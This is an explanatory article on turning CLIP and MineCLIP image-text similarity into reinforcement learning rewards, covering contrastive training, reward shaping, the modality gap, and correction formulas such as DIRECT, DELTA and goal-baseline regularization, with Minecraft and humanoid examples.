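# Image-text similarity as a reward for reinforcement learning

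## How an image-text encoder becomes a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, it is hard to write a formula for the reward. One alternative is to describe the task in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and use a pretrained model to measure how well a camera image matches it. The model is a contrastive image-text encoder, which consists of one neural network for images and one for text, trained so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A reward computed from the match between image and sentence is called a similarity reward, and the sentence is called the task prompt.

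### Agents, returns and hand-written rewards

The program that learns is the agent. At each step its world is in some state, which for a simulated robot means the positions and speeds of all its joints. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a reward arrives as a single number. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

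return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) name two of the basic difficulties in *Discovering Temporal Structure*: deciding which experience to gather (exploration) and working out which of many earlier decisions produced a result (credit assignment). Both get harder when the reward carries little information.

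Kneeling is hard to capture in a hand-written reward. The standard simulated humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, which depends on the height of the body's centre of mass. Rewarding a lower height instead would not single out kneeling, because a robot lying on its face also has a low centre of mass. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid to kneel from a one-sentence description. The human who judged the videos checked that both knees were on the floor and that the robot was not losing its balance or kneeling in the air. To code these criteria, an engineer would need contact readings for each knee, some measure of balance and weights for combining them. A reward for laying a carpet in the building game Minecraft is probably even harder to write, because counting carpet blocks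 can give scraps strewn across a field the same reward as a covered floor.

Instructions in ordinary language also leave a lot open. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks" in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. The L can be anywhere, in any orientation, with blue blocks around it, and a hand-written reward has to accept every such arrangement and reject the rest. In robotics, the usual shortcut is to add up the distances between gripper, object and target. Dang and Edelkamp (2023) point out in *CLIP-Motion* that such a sum tends to miss preconditions. To open a drawer, for example, the gripper must first hook the handle, but the distances are the same whether or not it has done so. The sum also requires exact coordinates, which a simulator provides but a real robot with a camera often lacks.

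### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and each such vector is an embedding. The measure of agreement between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

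cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Each training batch contains N image-caption pairs. The encoders embed all N images and all N captions, and the cosine similarities of every image with every caption form an N by N matrix. The true pairs are on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. Training should raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the rest.

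A batch of three, with invented similarities, shows how:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" | "a bowl of tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the car | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The program first divides every entry by a number called the temperature. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, so the bottom row, for the soup photo, becomes roughly 1.6, 2.9 and 3.6. A softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the row's total) turns these into probabilities of 8% for the dog caption, 30% for the car caption and 62% for the correct soup caption. The cross-entropy loss for the row is the negative logarithm of the correct caption's probability, about 0.49. The dog and car rows have lower losses, 0.16 and 0.21, and the average over rows is 0.29. The same calculation down the columns, where each caption has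 to pick out its photo, gives 0.27. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, 0.28, and is called symmetric cross-entropy because it treats images and captions alike. Gradient descent then adjusts both encoders to lower this loss, mostly by moving the soup photo closer to its own caption and away from the car's.

The temperature sets how strongly a small gap between similarities affects the probabilities. CLIP learns it along with the model's other parameters, but Radford and colleagues capped the scaling of the similarities at a factor of 100 because training became unstable without a limit. At that cap, the same three similarities in the soup row would give the right caption a probability of over 99%. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

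Two properties of this loss matter when the similarity is used as a reward. First, adding 0.1 to all nine entries of the table would leave every probability unchanged, so training determines how similarities compare with one another but not what a score of 0.25 means by itself. Second, a reward compares many images with one sentence, which corresponds to a single column of the table. Reinforcement learning replaces the dog, car and bowl of soup in that column with thousands of frames of the same robot on the same floor, and telling those apart requires much finer distinctions than most of those needed in training.

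### One turn of the loop

Before the agent's first action, the text encoder embeds the task prompt and the program stores the embedding. After each action, the simulator renders the new state as an image, and the image encoder embeds it. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the stored prompt embedding. The program saves the state, action, next state and reward, and the learning algorithm uses these records to update the policy.

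Rocamonde and colleagues refine the method by computing rewards in batches. New steps wait in a buffer without a reward until a batch has built up (3,200 frames in their humanoid runs). CLIP then scores the whole batch at once, and the steps move to a second buffer, from which the algorithm learns. They use CLIP zero-shot, meaning they don't train it further after pretraining. The learning algorithm receives only one number per frame from CLIP.

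Any standard learning algorithm works, since only the source of the reward has changed. DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, which suits a short list of actions such as "push left" and "push right". SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) handles continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) learns only from fresh runs of the current policy and limits how far each update can move it. DQN and SAC can reuse old steps many times after scoring each frame once, whereas PPO discards its steps after each round of updates and has to score new ones.

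### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A sparse reward is given only on success, while a dense reward is given at every step. Sparse rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player earns nothing until the character reaches a key, and a fall or a skull can kill the character on the way. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the standard algorithm A3C still scored 0 after 72 hours of play and more than 200 million frames.

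The loop above computes a cosine similarity for every frame, so its reward is dense. Other methods use sparse rewards. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) converts the encoder's output into a reward of 1 when the goal counts as reached and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode at the first 1. *RoboCLIP* (2023) compares the video of a whole episode with the text and gives the similarity as a single reward at the end. The paper calls this reward sparse, although even a failed episode gets a score.

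A common compromise, called reward shaping, is to keep the sparse reward and add smaller rewards for progress. This can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the start. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical example. Each move along a short track loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back therefore earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. With no discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal.

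Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. This is potential-based shaping. If the potential on the track rises by 3 per position, a forward move gains 3, a backward move loses 3, and the round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus. The general proof is short. Shaping lowers the best achievable return after any action in state s by Φ(s). That amount is the same for every action, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

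Image-text similarity can serve as the potential Φ, which is then higher for frames that look more like the task prompt, or as the reward itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction for shaping in general, between rewarding the agent with the value of Φ at each step and rewarding improvement in Φ. The choice depends on whether there is also a task reward whose optimal policy should be preserved. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms of the potential-based rewards cancel, and their discounted sum is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The agent has no control over the first state, and with the settings of the humanoid runs (γ = 0.95, 100 steps), the potential of the last state is discounted to about 0.6% of its value. Without a task reward, potential-based similarity therefore gives the agent very little to learn from. This is a good reason to use the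 similarity directly when it is the only reward, as Rocamonde and colleagues do. The theorem does not apply to a direct reward, however, and the agent will seek out whatever frames score highest and stay there, which is fine for kneeling if those frames show a kneeling robot.

### From language rewards to CLIP rewards

Rewards based on language are older than CLIP, but the early ones had to learn what words referred to from scratch in each environment. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to recognise whether a state of a small grid world satisfied an instruction, and gave the agent a reward of 1 or 0. The agent reached 99.5% success on instructions about spatial relations, though the best results took more than 100,000 examples of instructions with matching goal states, and 8,000 examples gave only 60%. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in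 Reinforcement Learning*, paid crowd workers to describe clips of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They trained a network on 6,870 filtered descriptions to judge whether an agent's actions fitted an instruction, and used its output as a potential for reward shaping. Over 15 tasks the agent completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 without the language. CLIP's pretraining seemed likely to make such data collection unnecessary, and three works of 2022 tested how far it did. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) used scores from pretrained models as a stand-in reward for learning from recorded robot data, with only limited success when the goal was a sentence instead of an image. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, used the dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as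 the reward. It rose as a pendulum swung towards upright, but for "yellow object close to a blue object" it dipped when the two were closest, and they later retrained the encoder. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, an encoder trained on YouTube videos of Minecraft. Rocamonde and colleagues published the simplest version a year later, using an unmodified CLIP and a single sentence.

### Measuring a match and asking a question

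The literature uses "vision-language model" both for encoders like CLIP and for models that generate text about an image. To get a reward from the second kind, one can show it a frame and ask whether the task is done, or have it describe the frame and compare the description with the goal. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) describes TOPReward, which asks such a model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the word "true" as the reward. A text-generating model processes the question and the image together, so its answer can depend on which block is on top of which, whereas a CLIP-style encoder compresses the image into one vector without reference to the task, and the task description comes in only at the final dot product.

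The encoder's advantage is speed. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP and about 2 seconds for a pipeline that writes a caption first. At those speeds, scoring a humanoid run of ten million steps one frame at a time would take about 14 hours with CLIP and about 231 days with the captioning pipeline. The paper also reports a test of whether each method gives higher scores to later stages of a robot task. CLIP, with a penalty for frames that resemble the starting scene, got 72% of the transitions right, compared with 67% for the best captioning pipeline. That difference is too small to rely on, because it amounts to one transition out of eighteen if the test consisted of six episodes with four frames each, as the description suggests.

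## Turning raw similarity into a usable reward

Rocamonde and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to kneel using unmodified cosine similarity as the reward. Many other methods process the similarity first, because a raw cosine varies over a narrow range, is well above zero even for a poor match, and shifts with lighting and background. The usual corrections compare the task prompt with other sentences, reward changes in the score instead of the score itself, or rescale the score. Most of these corrections can also change which behaviour earns the highest reward.

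### Why raw cosines are hard to learn from

With CLIP, even a well-matched image and sentence often have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on rewards for image generators, notes that CLIP-style encoders' scores concentrate in a narrow positive band because image and text embeddings occupy separate cones. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 72.5 degrees and 0.25 to 75.5 degrees, so a good frame and a poor one may differ by as little as three degrees.

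*Mind the Gap* (2022) first described this separation, known as the modality gap. Its usual measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Mind the Gap* traces it to the two encoders' random starting weights, which put images and text in different cones before any training, and argues that the contrastive loss then preserves the gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, and that only a few embedding dimensions drive it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, not to the combination of images and text. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says that a mechanistic explanation is still lacking.

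The effect on a reward is easier to work out. Let m be the average image embedding and n the average text embedding. Write the embedding of a frame as s = m + s′ and that of the task prompt as g = n + g′, both with length one. Their cosine is then

s · g = m·n + m·g′ + s′·n + s′·g′

For a given prompt, the first two terms are the same for every frame, so they add a constant offset. The third term varies from frame to frame but doesn't depend on the prompt. Only the fourth depends on how well the frame fits the prompt. A new light source or a different floor can change both the third and fourth terms.

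Moving the two cones together would not help, because adding the same vector d to every image embedding adds the same number, d·g, to every score. This leaves the ranking of the frames unchanged, apart from small effects of rescaling the vectors to length one. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier attempts in other applications and reports that such shifts usually made the match between images and text worse. Larger encoders mostly have a smaller gap, but *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the size of the gap did not track how well the encoders classified images.

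A scene's appearance can affect how well the reward works. When Rocamonde and colleagues gave the humanoid and its surroundings more realistic colours, success at kneeling rose from 36% to 91%. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of three pretrained models over expert robot episodes and found that they were very noisy and did not rise smoothly as the robot approached the goal. *MARVL* (2026) compares images from five robot tasks with the five instructions and shows that the scores only weakly favour the correct pairs.

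The constant offset does no harm if all episodes have the same length, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But if an episode ends when the task is done, a positive offset rewards the agent for not finishing. Suppose idle frames score 0.25, a successful frame scores 0.30 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent that idles forever collects 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, and one that succeeds immediately collects 0.30. The narrow range of scores can also be a problem. For example, if the size of SAC's bonus for randomness is fixed, a difference of 0.02 between two frames may be too small to outweigh it.

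### Competing prompts

One remedy imitates CLIP's training, in which each image has one right caption among many wrong ones. The program embeds the task prompt along with several negative prompts, which describe other tasks. A softmax then turns the similarities into a probability for the task prompt:

P = exp(s·g/τ) / Σₖ exp(s·gₖ/τ)

The sum runs over all N prompts, including the task prompt, and τ is the temperature. With τ = 0.01 and three prompts, the task prompt listed first, a frame with cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24 gets P = 0.94, while a frame with 0.26, 0.26 and 0.25 gets P = 0.42. The two frames differ by only 0.02 in raw cosine with the task prompt, but by 0.52 in probability. If brighter lighting then adds 0.03 to all three cosines of the second frame, its raw score rises to 0.29, above the first frame's 0.28, but its probability stays at 0.42. The softmax removes any change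 that adds the same amount to every cosine, but not changes that favour one prompt over another.

The choice of negative prompts determines what the probability measures. For "shear a sheep", *MineDojo* gives "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow" as example negatives. With these negatives, a sheep in view is not enough for a high probability, because "hunt a sheep" fits that picture about as well. If the negatives were about oceans and caves, any picture of a sheep would get a high probability.

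The softmax also shrinks the differences among good frames. In the example, P is 0.33 when the task prompt and both negatives score the same, and 0.91 when the task prompt leads both by 0.03. But increasing the lead from 0.05 to 0.08 raises P only from 0.987 to 0.999, so an agent that has a rough version of the pose gains little reward by improving it.

*MineDojo* turns P into a reward with a formula called DIRECT:

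r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Here 1/N is the probability of picking the task prompt at random. With three prompts, the two frames above earn 0.60 and 0.09, and a frame with P below one third earns nothing. Without the subtraction, frames that fit all three prompts equally badly would each earn 0.33, which would bring back the constant offset. Cutting the reward off at zero also keeps random variation among poor frames from influencing learning.

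*RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later used the same formula with 31 negative prompts from *MineDojo*'s task list, so the reward was max(P − 1/32, 0). *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides some support for the cut-off in a different setting, where the reward comes from a classifier that learns alongside the agent. A linear reward with a cut-off had less noise. The cut-off added about 23 skills in a test of how many distinct skills an agent could discover, but made almost no difference on an object-counting task.

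Another option is the binary reward in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, which gives the agent 1 and ends the episode as soon as P exceeds a threshold β. The agent then gets no reward for lingering near the goal, and discounting makes early success worth more than late success. The negative prompts are chosen at random from a list of goals achievable in the environment and stay the same throughout training. If they changed, the same frame could receive a reward of 1 one time and 0 another.

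A higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more real successes. The right value also depends on the temperature. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the first frame's probability from 0.94 to 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.9 it no longer counts as a success. *MineDojo* sets such a threshold for judging finished episodes by grouping their average scores into two clusters and taking the midpoint between the cluster centres. This works only if the episodes include both successes and failures. Errors do more harm than under DIRECT, because a frame that wrongly passes the threshold earns the full reward and ends the episode.

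### Rewarding change instead of level

A high probability at every step can be a reason to stand still. In *MineDojo*, agents told to find a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the Minecraft world, could learn to stare at the portal without moving closer. The remedy, called DELTA, is to reward the change in probability from one step to the next:

rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

An agent that stares at a portal with P = 0.8 earns 0.8 per step if P is the reward, but nothing under DELTA. If it walks closer and P rises to 0.9, it earns 0.1 once. Over an episode of T steps, the sum telescopes:

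(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_T₋₁) = P_T − P₀

Without discounting, only the first and last frames matter, and an agent that repeatedly approaches the portal and backs away gains nothing.

With discounting, the terms no longer cancel completely. Collecting the terms for each frame gives

return = (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²P_T₋₁) + γᵀ⁻¹P_T − P₀

The weights on P₁ to P_T add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the probabilities during the episode, minus the starting probability. If the episode never ends, the term for the last frame disappears, and the return is (1 − γ) times the return with P as the reward, minus a constant. Both rewards then have the same best policy, so if staring is best with P as the reward, it is also best under DELTA.

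The two rewards treat an episode that ends early differently. The formula above weights the last frame as if it lasted forever, so an agent trained with DELTA loses nothing by finishing early. With P as the reward, the agent loses 0.8 for every remaining step it could have spent looking at the portal. In episodes of fixed length, DELTA probably helps because of how the agent learns. Early in training, PPO has poor estimates of future returns and relies heavily on the rewards that closely follow an action. P then reinforces every action that keeps the portal in view, whereas DELTA reinforces only those that raise the probability.

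DELTA resembles potential-based shaping, in which the bonus would be γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁. The two differ by (1 − γ)Pₜ, which is 1% of the probability at each step with *MineDojo*'s discount factor of 0.99. This difference matters when there is no other reward, because exact potential-based shaping would then leave the agent almost nothing to learn from, while DELTA still rewards frames along the way. *MineDojo* uses DELTA for creative tasks that have no other reward, such as finding an ocean or laying a carpet.

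For animals and monsters, *MineDojo* uses DIRECT. It tested the formulas on four animal tasks, in which the agent also received a reward for success. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each:

| Task | DIRECT | Raw probability P | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
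| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

DIRECT differs from the raw probability only in subtracting 1/N and setting negative values to zero, so the size of the effect is surprising. Part of the reason may be that some episodes end early. A hunting episode ends once the agent kills any animal, and with the raw probability the agent then loses the roughly 1/N it would have earned at each remaining step just for wandering about. DIRECT did best on all four tasks, though the milking result varied a lot between training runs.

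DELTA may have failed on animals because it gives an agent no reward for following one at a constant distance. Animals move, so the agent has to follow one to keep it in view, and a reward for keeping it in view teaches the agent to follow. *MineDojo* also reports that DELTA worked better than DIRECT for static objects, but the published comparison has figures only for the animal tasks.

### Rewarding only new records

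Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, combined several corrections in DECKARD, an agent that learns to collect and craft items in Minecraft. MineCLIP scores how well recent frames match the goal, and the reward is

r = 0.005 × max(0, average score over the last 50 steps − 21)

The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 for adding the target item to its inventory. The scores are probably cosines multiplied by 100, as is usual for CLIP. If so, the subtraction removes an offset of 0.21 from the cosine. Averaging over 50 steps limits the effect of a frame that scores high by chance. If 49 scores are 21 and one is 35, the average is 21.28 and the reward is 0.0014.

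The factor of 0.005 isn't enough by itself to keep the similarity reward small compared with the reward of 1 for success. Without the rule that rewards only new records, an agent that held an average score of 25 would earn 0.02 per step, or 20 over an episode of 1,000 steps. With the rule, the agent earns nothing more for staring at a tree or walking back and forth after its first good view.

As a side effect, the rule rewards gradual progress more than sudden progress, because the reward at each new record depends on the score itself rather than the size of the improvement. Suppose the smoothed score starts at 21 and climbs through 22, 23, 24 and 25, setting a new record each time. The agent receives 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.050. If the score jumps straight to 25, the agent receives only 0.020. *MineDojo*'s hand-written reward for approaching a cow, which served as a comparison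 for MineCLIP, avoids this by rewarding the agent only for how much it beats its previous closest distance. Applied to DECKARD's scores, that rule would give 0.020 in both cases.

Rewarding only new records suits targets that don't move, such as trees and sand. If the target can run away, the agent may already have had its best view, and chasing the target would then bring no further reward. *MineDojo*'s hand-written reward for hunting a cow therefore resets the closest distance each time the agent hits the animal. Some tasks also call for a reward for staying in place. Mining a block requires the agent to stay next to it for several steps, so Liu and colleagues add 2 per step to their similarity reward when the agent is within 1.5 blocks of the target.

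### Displacement from the starting image

Robot tasks often begin with a full view of the objects involved. A closed microwave on a table already matches "open the microwave" fairly well, because most of the sentence and most of the picture are about a microwave. Adeniji and colleagues tested a reward that subtracts this common content, using a formula from *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*:

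r = (s − s₀) · (g − g₀)

Here s₀ is the embedding of the first image in the episode, and g₀ is the embedding of a sentence that describes the opposite action, such as "close the microwave". The reward is high if the picture has changed in the same direction as the text. Multiplying out the brackets shows what each subtraction does:

r = (s·g − s·g₀) − (s₀·g − s₀·g₀)

The second bracket depends only on the starting image and the two sentences, so it stays constant throughout an episode. Subtracting it sets the starting reward to zero and makes episodes with different tables or lighting easier to compare, but it doesn't affect how frames within an episode rank. The second sentence does affect the ranking. If the starting image has cosines of 0.27 with "open" and 0.29 with "close", and a later image has cosines of 0.29 and 0.28, the later image's reward is 0.01 − (−0.02) = 0.03. If a lamp raises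 both of the later image's cosines by 0.02, the reward is still 0.03.

The displacement reward was still noisy. Adeniji and colleagues plotted it alongside two other noisy scores and concluded that an agent was unlikely to learn a stable solution from any of the three. They used the rewards to encourage useful exploration before training on the real task. For most of that work they preferred the score of R3M, a model that takes the first image, the current image and the instruction together. Training on videos of people doing everyday tasks taught R3M to give later frames higher scores, so it learns a measure of progress instead of calculating one by subtraction, as the displacement formula does.

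### Goal-baseline regularization

Some goals, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", have no obvious opposite, but it is easy to describe the same scene without the goal, as "a humanoid robot". Rocamonde and colleagues use this description, the baseline prompt, to shrink the part of the image embedding that is unrelated to the difference between the two prompts. They call this method goal-baseline regularization.

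Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the task prompt, the baseline prompt and the image, all scaled to length one, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the regularization. To see what this does, describe the closest point by its position t along the line, with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the goal:

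proj_L(s) = b + t(g − b)

The image embedding is this point plus a remainder u, which is perpendicular to the line. Substituting s = proj_L(s) + u into the reward, the vector inside the norm becomes

proj_L(s) + (1 − α)u − g = −(1 − t)(g − b) + (1 − α)u

The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add:

R = 1 − ½ [(1 − t)²‖g − b‖² + (1 − α)²‖u‖²]

The first part measures how far the image is from the goal along the line, and the second measures how far it is from the line. Increasing α reduces the second part. At α = 0, the formula is 1 − ½‖s − g‖². Because both vectors have length one, ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g, so R = s·g, the ordinary cosine similarity.

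At α = 1 the remainder disappears and only t matters. Projecting s onto the line gives

t = (s − b)·(g − b) / ‖g − b‖² = ½ + (s·g − s·b) / ‖g − b‖²

The reward now depends on the image only through s·g − s·b, its cosine similarity to the task prompt minus its cosine similarity to the baseline prompt, so any offset common to both cancels.

Suppose the two prompts have a cosine of g·b = 0.90, so that ‖g − b‖² = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. State A has s·g = 0.28 and s·b = 0.25, and state B has 0.30 and 0.29. B scores higher on the raw cosine, 0.30 to 0.28, although it fits "a humanoid robot" almost as well as "a humanoid robot kneeling". At α = 1, A scores higher, with t = 0.65 and R = 0.988 against B's t = 0.55 and R = 0.980. Most of the distance to the task prompt is unrelated to the goal. For state A, the squared distance is 1.44, of which less than 2% lies along the line through the two prompts. The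 rest comes from the modality gap and from everything in the picture that the two prompts do not distinguish.

Intermediate values of α have a simple interpretation. Replacing ‖u‖² by ‖s − g‖² − (1 − t)²‖g − b‖² and collecting terms gives

R(α) = (1 − α)² R(0) + (1 − (1 − α)²) R(1)

This is a weighted average of the ordinary cosine and the fully projected reward. At α = 0.5, the cosine has a weight of only 25%. In the example, A's reward exceeds B's once α passes about 0.47. Rocamonde and colleagues tune α because the direction from baseline to goal may leave out something relevant. They found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

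The method corrects the ranking of frames but doesn't make the reward's scale easier to learn from. At α = 1, the rewards of A and B are both close to 1 and differ by only 0.008, compared with 0.02 for the raw cosines. If the baseline prompt is too similar to the task prompt, a better match can even earn a lower reward. The reward peaks at t = 1, where the frame's lead, s·g − s·b, equals 1 − g·b. With g·b = 0.90, the peak is at a lead of 0.10, which few frames are likely to reach. With g·b = 0.98, it is at 0.02, so a frame with a lead of 0.03 earns less than one with a lead of 0.02.

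The difference s·g − s·b also links goal-baseline regularization to the softmax and the displacement reward. With a single negative prompt b, the softmax probability is 1/(1 + exp(−(s·g − s·b)/τ)), so up to the peak it ranks frames the same way as goal-baseline regularization at α = 1. Within an episode, the displacement reward also gives this ranking if it uses the same second sentence. In practice, the methods differ mainly in that sentence, which can describe another task, the opposite action, or the scene without the goal.

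### Rescaling and running normalization

The scale of raw similarity scores also varies with the encoder and the task. RoboCLIP, which compares videos, uses dot products, which depend on the lengths of the embeddings as well as their directions. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) found that RoboCLIP's scores for successful videos of the same simulated robot task differed by a factor of up to 1,000. The paper's learning algorithm took rewards between 0 and 1, so the scores had to be converted separately for each task.

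The conversion from similarity to reward uses three demonstrations of the task. The program cuts them into all possible 32-frame clips and computes each clip's similarity to the target demonstration. The 5th percentile of these similarities becomes a reward of 0, the 95th becomes 1, and values in between scale linearly. Values below this range become 0 and values above it become 1, which stops extreme scores from dominating but also removes the differences among scores at each end.

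Without demonstrations, one can estimate the scale from the agent's own experience. Running normalization tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards so far and replaces each reward r with (r − μ)/σ. If the cosines average 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a frame at 0.28 gets a reward of +2 and one at 0.25 gets −1. Rewards of this size suit most learning algorithms.

The drawback is that the reward for a given frame changes during training. Once the agent has improved and the average has risen to 0.28, the frame that used to earn +2 earns 0. This affects PPO less than DQN and SAC, whose stored steps would mix rewards from different scales. One solution is to store the raw cosines and normalize them only when the algorithm draws them for an update. Another is to measure μ and σ once, on frames from a random policy, and keep them fixed. The captioning method ESPER similarly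 uses a fixed gain and bias.

If episodes can end early, subtracting the average can also give the agent a reason to end them. About half of all steps now have a negative reward, so an agent that is doing badly can avoid more negative reward by ending the episode, for example by falling over. Dividing by σ without subtracting μ avoids this but keeps the positive offset, which rewards the agent for not finishing.

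### Which changes keep the best policy

If similarity is the only reward, some of these corrections make learning easier without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Others change the goal itself, often on purpose:

| Change | Does the best policy stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by a fixed positive number | Yes |
| Subtracting a fixed number, or the starting image's score | Yes, if all episodes have the same length |
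| Softmax, threshold or cut-off at zero | Not in general |
| DELTA in place of P | Yes, if episodes never end; otherwise the last frame counts for more |
| Subtracting the score of a second sentence | Not in general |
| Rewarding only new records | Not in general |
| Goal-baseline regularization with α above 0 | Not in general |
| Running normalization | Yes, once μ and σ have settled, if all episodes have the same length |

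A "no" in this table is not necessarily a fault. The best policy under the raw cosine may be to find the camera view that scores highest, and adding a second sentence is useful because it changes which policy is best.

When similarity is instead added to an environment's own task reward, the aim is to preserve the best policy for the task reward. Among these formulas, only exact potential-based shaping, γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁, guarantees this, and if episodes can end early, the potential must also be set to zero at the end. DELTA comes close because its discounted return is an average of probabilities minus P₀, so its contributions to two policies that begin in the same state can differ by at most 1. It cannot reverse the order of two policies whose task returns differ by more than that. DIRECT has no such limit. With 32 prompts and γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps P near 1 can collect a return of almost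 97, enough to make it ignore a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

To compare rewards without training an agent on each, Rocamonde and colleagues use a measure that ignores the harmless changes. It is called the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. For rewards that depend only on the state the agent reaches, it reduces to

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of states. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it unchanged, so one can compare cosines around 0.25 directly with human labels of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the same reason, a small EPIC distance is no guarantee that an agent will learn. A reward that varies between 0.25 and 0.26 gets the same distance as a copy stretched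 to run from 0 to 1, even if the learning algorithm can make use of only the stretched version.

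## Video-text rewards in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players roam a randomly generated world of blocks, gather materials, fight monsters and build whatever they like. Because the game has no score to maximise, it is a natural place to try rewards based on language. *MineDojo*, a project by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, turned it into a test bed with two main kinds of task. A program can check success on the 1,581 programmatic tasks, such as milking a cow, from the state of the game. The 1,560 creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", have no simple test of success. The project also collected 730,000 YouTube videos of people playing and talking, totalling 33 years of footage, and used some of that footage to train MineCLIP, a model that compares a sentence with a short video instead of a single picture.

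### How MineCLIP learned from YouTube

Players often describe what they are doing, so their words can serve as captions. The researchers searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. They took a passage of 16 to 77 tokens (words or parts of words) around each match, picked a random moment within it, and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around that moment. This gave 640,000 pairs of video and text. The text doesn't always describe the video, since a player who mentions a sheep may be looking at something else.

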